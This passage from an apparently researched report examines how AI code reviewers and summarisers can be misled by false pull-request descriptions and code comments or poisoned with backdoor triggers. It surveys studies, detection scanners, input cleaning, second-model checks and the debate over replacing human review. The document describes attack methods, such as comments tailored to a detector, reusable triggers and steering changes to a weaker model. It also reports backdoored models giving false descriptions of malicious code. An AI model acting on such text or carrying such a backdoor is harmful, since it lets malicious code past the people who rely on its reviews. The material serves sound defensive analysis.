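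Removing the pull request's description restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases. This worked in 12 of the 17 Claude Code cases but only four of the 15 CodeRabbit cases, because the commit message and comments could mislead CodeRabbit too. Removing all three restored detection in another 12 cases. The reviewers had approved the remaining four changes even without misleading text.

Newer models do better against descriptions that are not tailored to them. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) also reintroduced old vulnerabilities, and gave eight reviewing models 1,062 pull requests with 15 kinds of misleading description. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more under every kind, while weaker models rejected less than 40% under the most effective kinds. Claims that the reviewer could not check against the change misled the models most, and claims that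 the code visibly contradicted often failed. When the kind of description that worked best on GLM-5 led it to approve a change, it rejected the same code under other descriptions over 80% of the time.

Melo and colleagues kept only pull requests that had fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano, then included both models among the eight they tested, so those two models' rejection rates look worse than they would on an ordinary sample. The benchmark also had no harmless pull requests, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score, and the other studies suggest that how readily models raise an alarm varies a great deal.

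### False comments in the code

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) reached a much more reassuring conclusion. He wrote 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and tested eight models on versions with different comments. The project took 14,012 evaluations in total. Comments written to hide the vulnerability changed a model's detection rate by at most five percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This was true of models that found over 90% of the vulnerabilities and of one that found only 53%.

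The test was less sensitive than the total number of evaluations suggests. Each model's main comparison used at most 100 pairs of programs. If the comments had hidden five vulnerabilities and revealed none, the exact test would have given $p = 0.0625$, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The scoring could also have hidden some failures. Thornton counted a vulnerability as found if the answer contained a relevant keyword, so a model that repeated a comment's denial could get credit for a detection. He checked 14 answers about code with the most elaborate comments and found one such error, which suggests that these errors were uncommon, though the margin of error is wide.

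Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) offers evidence that people already try this outside the laboratory. It describes scripts found on the company's platform in March 2026 that contained thousands of lines of false reassurance addressed to AI reviewers. The company added similar comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models. On average, the models detected 67.3% of the original scripts, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter.

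Cloudflare concludes that a few comments deceive the models but a great many expose the attacker. File size could explain much of this pattern, though. The same number of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models detected nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of the comments. The test is therefore better evidence that models struggle to find harmful code in a huge file than that sparse comments deceive them.

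### Why the results disagree

Two of these studies tested Llama 3.3, with seemingly opposite results. In Thornton's test, false comments lowered the model's detection rate from 72% to 71%. When Shahriar and colleagues attached forged details about a change's author, purpose and earlier checks, the model reversed 97% of its correct detections.

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies counted. Thornton's one-point drop is a net figure. With the comments, Llama missed 12 vulnerabilities that it had found without them, but found 11 that it had missed. Shahriar and colleagues counted only the losses. By their measure, Thornton's result would be 12 out of 72, or 17%. That is still far from 97%, and some of the 12 may be due to chance, because Thornton ran each test once.

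Differences in the task probably account for much of the rest. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long and contained flaws that ordinary scanning tools could also find. The other study used functions from real C and C++ projects, where a model may be less certain and so easier to sway. The position of the text may matter too, because a statement in the user's question carries more authority than a comment in the code under review. Thornton suggests that training models to rank instructions this way helps explain their resistance.

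Stronger models are usually harder to mislead, but to varying degrees. The same forged details reversed 16% of correct detections for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33% for GPT 5.2 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 75% to 97% for the five open-weight models. A prompt warning the model to distrust such details cut the rates for GPT and Gemini to below 10%, but raised Claude's to 25%.

The comment's wording makes the largest difference. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested four vulnerability detectors. One fixed comment reversed 3% to 17% of correct verdicts, while comments adapted to each detector reversed over 90%. Thornton tested only fixed comments and acknowledges that an attacker could adapt them. His result is therefore compatible with the others, but it does not support the broad reassurance in his title.

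### Poisoning a model or misleading a sound one

Misleading a sound model requires far less access than poisoning one. Anyone who submits a pull request already writes its description and comments, while poisoning requires a way into the training data or a tampered copy of the model that someone downloads. The most effective misleading texts do require a copy of the review tool to practise on. Getting one is realistic for open-source projects that publish their review settings, but harder for a company's private system.

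The same backdoor trigger can work on one function after another for as long as the reviewer keeps the model, and in many laboratory tests it worked nearly every time. A description tailored to one change is less dependable and of little use for the next change. When Alexopoulos and colleagues repeated the reviews of changes that had passed, Claude Code approved them again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. The results for Llama suggest that an attacker may be able to reuse a standard text against weaker models.

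The two attacks also leave different evidence. A false comment is in plain English and stays in the file, so an investigator can delete it, run the same model again and see whether the answer changes. A backdoor's trigger may be an ordinary-looking variable name with no claim to check, so the investigator may not know what to remove.

Using a more capable model gives some protection against misleading text but in principle none against poisoning, since Souly and colleagues showed that larger models can learn backdoors too. Switching to a model without the backdoor removes that threat, but the new model, even if sound, may still be misled by a well-adapted argument.

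Hiding the description, commit message and comments removes the misleading text. It also removes some useful context, and it leaves triggers in dead code, names or coding style untouched. Hiding names as well could disable some of those triggers. In two examples from *When Names Disappear* (2025), summaries of short algorithms remained correct without the original names, but the paper also reports that summaries of larger classes could turn into line-by-line narration.

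Another weakness of misleading text is that the human reviewer can read it too. Alexopoulos and colleagues expect that their descriptions would make people suspicious, but they did not test this. An attacker who poisons the summariser need not put any false claim in the submission, because the reviewer's own tool supplies it. Attackers therefore still have a reason to poison the summariser if they expect a careful human reader or a tool that hides the surrounding text from the model.

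## Safeguards available at the end of 2026

Teams that use machine-written code summaries usually didn't train the model, so they can't filter its training data. They can still choose where the model comes from, test it, change its input and limit how much they rely on its summaries.

### Signed models

A digital signature lets a team confirm that it has the file the publisher released. The publisher runs the model file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and signs that string with a secret key. The team computes the hash of its own copy and checks it against the signature using the publisher's public key. Changing even one of the model's billions of parameters would change the hash.

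A valid signature shows only who released a model file and that nobody has changed it since. Checking the signature therefore stops an attacker who swaps the file on a download site, but not one who publishes a tampered model under a name of their own and signs it, or one whose poisoned functions ended up in an honest publisher's training data.

Signatures also become harder to trace as people adapt models. Fine-tuning a model, or compressing it to run on a smaller machine, changes its parameters, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever made the changes has to sign the new file and state which model it came from.

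The food delivery company DoorDash already does part of this. It told congressional investigators that it checks model files with cryptographic hashes and treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, as Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*.

### Records of a model's origin

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model and training datasets. If someone discovered a poisoned project on GitHub, a team with such lists could work out which of its models were trained on it. The list would not expose the poison by itself, because an entry for CodeSearchNet's Java functions would not show that twenty of the 454,451 are poisoned.

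Many users don't know which base model they have. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, warning that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). Anysphere, one of the three companies they examined, built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public found out only after an outside developer identified the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

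Chinese open-weight models are also used for code review. DoorDash's co-founder wrote in July 2026 that the company's AI code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5 (quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*).

Published accounts of the House report mention no planted backdoor. Bot Mutiny lists two pieces of security evidence. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects, and another assessment concluded that one Chinese model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Neither shows that anyone planted a trigger. Uren calls the discussion of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system might have hard-to-detect problems. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have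 seen more than they published.

The finding about insecure code looks like a backdoor from the outside, because particular words in a prompt change the output. Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025) describes a similar result that the security company CrowdStrike found for DeepSeek-R1. Arghire's *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (October 2026) reports on tests of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the prompt named a US defence contractor as the customer. Such a difference could come from deliberate tampering or from patterns in ordinary training data, and the output alone doesn't show which. The tests covered writing code, not explaining it, but a team could test a summariser in the same way by giving it one function under several company names and comparing the answers.

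The committee chairs make twelve recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The Trump administration has separately considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

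Better records would help against poisoned summarisers much more than a ban on models from particular countries, because an attacker anywhere can publish false docstrings or upload a retrained copy of an American model. A commentary in War on the Rocks attributes the difficulty of auditing AI software to the technology rather than to China. People can't readily inspect tens of billions of parameters, and developers can stay anonymous online.

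The NSA, CISA and FBI have also warned about Chinese AI companies, but over distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In the summary of *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accuse six companies of copying American models this way and do not discuss poisoned models. NIST's classification of attacks, described earlier, does include backdoor poisoning as a separate category.

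### Scanners for large language models

Someone who has a model's file can also search it for a backdoor. EliBadCode did this for models that choose between a few answers. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains why the same approach struggles with large language models. The tester knows neither the trigger nor the answer the attacker wants it to produce, so they have to search for both at once, and that search tends to swing back and forth without settling.

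A scanner called BAIT searches only for the backdoor's target sentence. It relies on the idea that a model that has memorised such a sentence will often complete it when given just the first token, even without the trigger. The tester gives the model ordinary prompts, starts each response with the same possible first token and checks whether the same long sentence follows every time. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the tester has to try only 50,000 first tokens rather than every possible sentence.

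BAIT could suit a summariser that always writes the same false sentence. But false summaries start with the same words as true ones, such as "This" or "Returns", so a clean continuation might be more likely than the false one unless the trigger is present. The low false trigger rates in earlier experiments don't rule this out, because the model generated its own first word in those tests.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published in February, presents a scanner that looks for the trigger by using three common signs of a backdoor:

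- The model has memorised its poisoned examples unusually well and can be made to repeat parts of them.
- When the trigger appears, the model pays attention to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes nearly certain.
- Incomplete or slightly altered versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner first prompts the model with the markers that normally separate the turns of a chat. This can make the model repeat fragments of its training data, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings from these fragments, scores each against the three signs and returns a ranked list. It works without retraining the model or knowing what the backdoor does.

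Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Six other models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code that varied from prompt to prompt. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of these six.

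Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all thirteen about one time in eighteen. The rate matters because backdoored models are presumably rare. If a company scanned 500 models and only one was backdoored, a 2% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms and at most one real detection.

Most summariser experiments use a fixed target sentence, and the scanner handles fixed-output backdoors best. But it is designed for GPT-like models, whereas CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART have a separate part that reads the whole function first. A trigger made of varied names or coding style would also leave no single string to find, although the leaked fragments might still reveal the repeated target sentence. Like EliBadCode, the scanner needs the model's parameters, which rules out most commercial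 models. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked this on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and scores each prompt $x$ by how much they differ:

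$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\big\|h^{\text{clean}}_\ell(x)-h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\big\|$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the list of numbers that a model computes at layer $\ell$. A high score suggests that the suspect model does something that its imitator did not learn.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models. They scored the top ten groups in each ranking by how closely the groups related to the backdoor, with 1 as a perfect score. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. Prompts merely related to the trigger also stood out, so a tester doesn't have to find the trigger itself.

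That last advantage may not carry over to code. One of the researchers' backdoors responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, and a large set of ordinary prompts will probably include some about Harry Potter. It is much less clear which ordinary functions count as related to a line of dead code or a rare kind of loop. The researchers also specified a few of the related groups by hand, and none of their backdoors produced false descriptions of code. The difference between the two models could also disappear if the supposedly clean model had learned the same backdoor.

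*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (November 2026) describes another scanner, whose main problem is false alarms. In its first test, on three backdoored models and five clean ones, the scanner rated the clean ones "suspicious" instead of "clean". A team that rejected every model rated suspicious would therefore have rejected the clean ones too.

If a scan finds a convincing trigger, replacing the model is safer than retraining it on ordinary data, because ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that some specialised methods do better. Replacement can be slow, however. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash told the House committees it could take up to six months to replace a Chinese model embedded in a larger system, though it could move most other uses almost immediately.

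### Training settings and cleaned input

A team that fine-tunes its own summariser can train with larger batches and make the model's word choice more random. Both steps take little effort and weakened sparse backdoors in Wang and colleagues' tests, but neither is reliable, and the added randomness can make summaries less accurate even when no backdoor is triggered.

Cleaning the code before the model reads it works without any access to the training. Each step removes a different kind of trigger.

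| Step before summarising | What it can remove | What remains or gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide comments and the pull request description | False claims, and triggers inside comments | Triggers in the code stay, and useful context goes |
| Replace names with neutral ones | Triggers made of function or variable names | Dead code and style stay, and the meaning in honest names goes |
| Delete code that provably never runs | Simple dead-code triggers | Dead code behind conditions that tools can't prove false |
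| Rewrite the code in a standard style | Many triggers of all kinds | About a third of style triggers, going by the average in Ye and colleagues' tests |

When code is cleaned to remove possible triggers before it is summarised, the model describes the cleaned version, which may no longer do the same thing as the original. A language model that rewrites a function might drop the malicious line along with the trigger. The summary would then be accurate for the rewritten function but omit the malicious behaviour in the original. Reviewers and security tools should therefore always work from the original code.

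Comparing summaries of the original and cleaned code could be more useful than relying on the cleaned version alone. If a summariser describes the original function as loading training data but the cleaned version as sending customer records to an outside server, the reviewer can see that something is wrong without knowing what the trigger was. Innocent differences would be common, because removing names and comments removes information. The method would also miss any trigger that survived the cleaning. It follows from how triggers work, but it would need testing on poisoned summarisers before a team could rely on it.

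### Checks that do not rely on the summary

Jha, Anand and colleagues surveyed 142 studies in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (November 2026) and found that most defences for AI-assisted programming rely on a model's judgement and address one threat at a time. A backdoor attacks that judgement, so reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from a language model.

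**Static analysis** tools apply fixed rules to the code instead of asking a model. For the function that copies customer records to an outside server, a tool could trace the records from the database to the network connection and report the path. Neither the dead line that changes the summary nor a reassuring comment would affect this result. But static analysis misses flaws that break no general rule, such as the reusable coupon in Wang and colleagues' example. It also raises false alarms, and a reviewer may use a reassuring summary as a reason to dismiss its warnings.

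**Running the code in isolation** means executing it on a separate machine, with false data, and recording what it does. If the program tries to contact an unknown server, the attempt appears in the recording even if the summary omits it. This works best for complete programs and is harder for a small change that needs the rest of a company's system to run. It also reveals only what happens during the test, and malicious code can stay inactive until a certain date, until its owner sends a command, or until it runs on a particular company's network.

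**Summaries tied to lines** must cite the code that supports each statement, which makes false descriptions easier to check. A poisoned model that claimed the record-copying function loaded training data would have to cite lines that don't do that. If it skipped the lines that send the data, an ordinary program could flag them as unexplained without using a model.

Attaching explanations to particular lines of code works only if the reviewer reads the malicious lines, because the poisoned model could still attach a false but plausible statement to them. Gao and colleagues' experiment gives only weak evidence that such explanations encourage people to think critically.

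### A second summariser

A team can also have two models describe the same code and investigate when they disagree. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each of two models misses 5% of malicious changes, meaning that it describes them as harmless. If the misses are independent, both models miss the same change only 0.25% of the time, because $0.05\times0.05=0.0025$. If both learned from the same poisoned data, they may miss exactly the same changes, and the second model adds nothing. The cases in between follow from the correlation $\rho$ between their misses:

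$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share that each model misses alone. The table applies this to 10,000 malicious changes.

| Correlation between the models' misses | Missed by both | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25 | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 120 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | about 263 | 2.6% |
| 1 (identical) | 500 | 5% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 makes shared misses almost five times as common as independent ones would be.

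An attacker can do much better than these averages. Suppose the 5% consists of changes that happen to contain a trigger both models have learned. An attacker who knows the trigger can add it to every malicious change, and both models will then miss nearly all of them. If someone had instead poisoned the models separately with different triggers, the attacker would need to know both and fit them into the same code.

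Truly independent models are difficult to find. Two tools with different names may run on the same base model, as the Cursor case shows. Models from different companies usually learn from much of the same public code. Distillation also links models, since a model trained on a rival's answers can pick up its mistakes. Chen and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 through a small imitator relied on such a link. Better records of each model's origin would help a team choose a second model as well as the first.

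The two models also have to check the same code. DoorDash's reviewer, as its co-founder described it, divides the work between an open-weight model and a commercial one according to difficulty. This saves money but doesn't provide a second opinion. An attacker might be able to get a malicious change sent to the weaker model by making it look simple.

Two free-text summaries are hard to compare because even accurate descriptions of the same function seldom use the same words. Asking both models the same specific questions, such as whether the code contacts a server, reads passwords or deletes files, would make disagreements clearer. Using a second model also means more false alarms. If each model flags 10% of harmless changes, and the team investigates every change that either model flags, it will investigate up to 20% of harmless changes, or 19% if the errors are independent.

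### Keeping approval separate from the summary

The simplest safeguard is a rule that a summary never counts as approval. Reviewers can use the summary to find their way around a change, but they need a different check to justify merging it. This limits the damage from any false summary, whether it comes from a backdoor, a misleading comment or an ordinary mistake.

For sensitive code, a person should read the change itself, preferably before seeing the summary. Sensitive code includes anything that handles logins, payments or personal data, and the scripts that build and release the software. Telling reviewers to keep an open mind is unlikely to be enough, because an explanation can sway people who never mention it as a reason for their decision. Reading the code first should help, although Gao and colleagues did not test this.

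The team also has to decide which changes are sensitive without relying on the summariser. If the model's description determined who looked at the code, a poisoned model could steer a malicious change to a lighter review. Fixed rules are safer. For example, the team could require a person to read any change that touches certain folders, adds a network connection or brings in new outside code.

These rules are harder to follow as AI agents write more of the code. Jha and colleagues divide AI programming tools into six levels of autonomy. At the second-highest level, an agent plans, writes, tests and submits a change on its own, and a person approves only the finished result, such as a pull request. If the same agent also writes the summary, the reviewer's understanding of the change comes from the agent whose work is under review.

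### The case for replacing human inspection

Some researchers think most code should no longer require human review. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that AI agents can meet every goal of code review more cheaply than people can. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reading colleagues' changes, and a change often waits more than a day for a response. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so reviewers fall behind and approve whatever looks right. In his view, human review of AI-written code then gives only the appearance of a check.

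He proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before the code is merged. Agents should also be able to answer "I don't know". People would still approve high-risk changes, unusual design choices and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

Monperrus's criticism of human review has good support. He cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviews there did not catch deep errors. The studies by Bappy and colleagues and by Kaufman also suggest that people often miss security problems and false claims about code. A tired reviewer who reads little more than the summary adds almost nothing to the model's own assessment. An agent that runs the tests and examines every file at least gathers its own evidence.

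His evidence that agents are ready to take over is weaker. He presents no new experiment, and relies partly on a benchmark in which the best agents fix more than 80% of real problems reported on GitHub. An agent fixing a reported problem has a description of what is wrong and tests to confirm the repair, while an agent looking for malicious code has neither, and someone may have designed the code to fool it.

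Monperrus concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request and that no complete defence exists. He also accepts that a model may overlook the same kinds of flaw it tends to write, and recommends specialised security models for that reason. He does not address the possibility of a reviewing model poisoned in advance. Agreement between agents protects against this only if the agents have not learned the same backdoor.

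He also calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same verdict. But Alexopoulos and colleagues got different verdicts when they repeated reviews of the same changes, so an attacker may be able to get a rejected change approved by resubmitting it.

The strongest reason to keep human reviewers is that they fail in different ways from models. An attacker can download an open-weight reviewer and test malicious code against it in private until something gets through. If thousands of companies use that model, the same trigger may work on all of them. An attacker can't test code against a particular human reviewer in this way, and a trigger planted in a model has no effect on someone who reads the code directly, though it can still mislead someone who reads only the model's summary.

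Supporters of agents reasonably reply that people will never have time to read everything. They argue that requiring people to inspect every change would mostly produce careless approvals, and that a team might be safer using several good agents and having people read a few changes carefully. This is probably right for spelling corrections and changes to a page's layout.

In practice, the two sides disagree mainly about which changes are routine. Monperrus includes updates to dependencies (outside software that a program relies on) among the changes that agents can approve alone. But these updates bring in code written by strangers, often far more than anyone will read, and give an attacker a convenient way to deliver both malicious code and a trigger. They belong with the sensitive changes, at least when the new version gains access to the network or secret data.

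A workable compromise is to let agents block changes but not approve them. Agents could stop bad code at any hour and explain why, which keeps much of the benefit Monperrus describes. A poisoned agent could fail to flag malicious code, but it couldn't let any in by itself. Tests and static analysis could approve routine changes, leaving people more time to read the sensitive ones.
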